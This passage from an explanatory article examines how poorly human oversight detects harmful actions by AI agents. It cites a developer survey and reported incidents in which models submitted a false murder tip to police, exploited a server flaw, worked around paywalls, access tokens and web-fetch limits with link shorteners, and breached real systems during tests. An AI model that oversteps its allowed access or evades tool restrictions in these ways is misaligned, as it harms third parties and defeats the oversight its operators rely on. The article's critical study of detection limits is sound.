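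The problems people have noticed also affect where they look next. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want a pause over ambiguous instructions. The survey found similar links for agents that exceeded the request or used too much time or money, but not for risky commands.

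Adding checks where agents have gone wrong before is sensible. But people who check only where they have noticed errors will keep finding errors of those types, and other types will look rare in their records.

### The actions nobody noticed

The false murder tip shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed. According to Bot Mutiny, the model submitted it on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam marking limited the harm but didn't alert Anthropic or the police to what the model was doing.

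Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. This was part of the problem, because a reviewer who compared the model's actions with that list could have approved the tip. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a report against an incomplete list of requirements can miss an omission.

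The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic states that the cases it had identified by then had minimal real-world impact.

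That assessment covers only the cases that someone found. Anthropic's test of its new safeguards has the same limit. The safeguards blocked all of the described cases, but people had already noticed those errors, so the test can't show how many unnoticed actions the safeguards would stop. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. This precaution doesn't depend on recognising each bad action.

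An earlier search shows why a count of known incidents is only a minimum. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, and the affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether the company could confirm that these were the only incidents. The first scan had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January. The first scan had therefore found at most three quarters of the incidents, since others may still be undiscovered.

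Delays have the same bias as counts. The 72 days come from an action that somebody eventually found, and an average over such cases leaves out every action that nobody has found yet.

These incidents can't provide a general catch rate. They happened in tests and internal use, where models had unusual tasks, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use. A company that searches harder will also report more incidents than one that barely looks, even if its systems are safer. The cases do show that actions can go unnoticed for months, even at a company that studies such actions. A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence of good supervision unless it comes with an estimate of how many the search would have missed.

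### Questions to ask about a study

- Did participants judge who made each item, or whether it was right?
- Which outputs is the conclusion about, and did the researchers draw their items from those outputs?
- How many items did they discard, and by what rule?
- Who or what first identified the errors, and which errors would that method have missed?
- How many errors of each type were there, and how many of each did people catch?
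- What mix of errors do reviewers face in use, and how does anyone know?
- How many sound items did people flag, and what share of all the items was faulty?
- Did participants have the time, tools and warning that real reviewers have?
- If the AI acts on its own, would a person see a harmful action in time to stop it?
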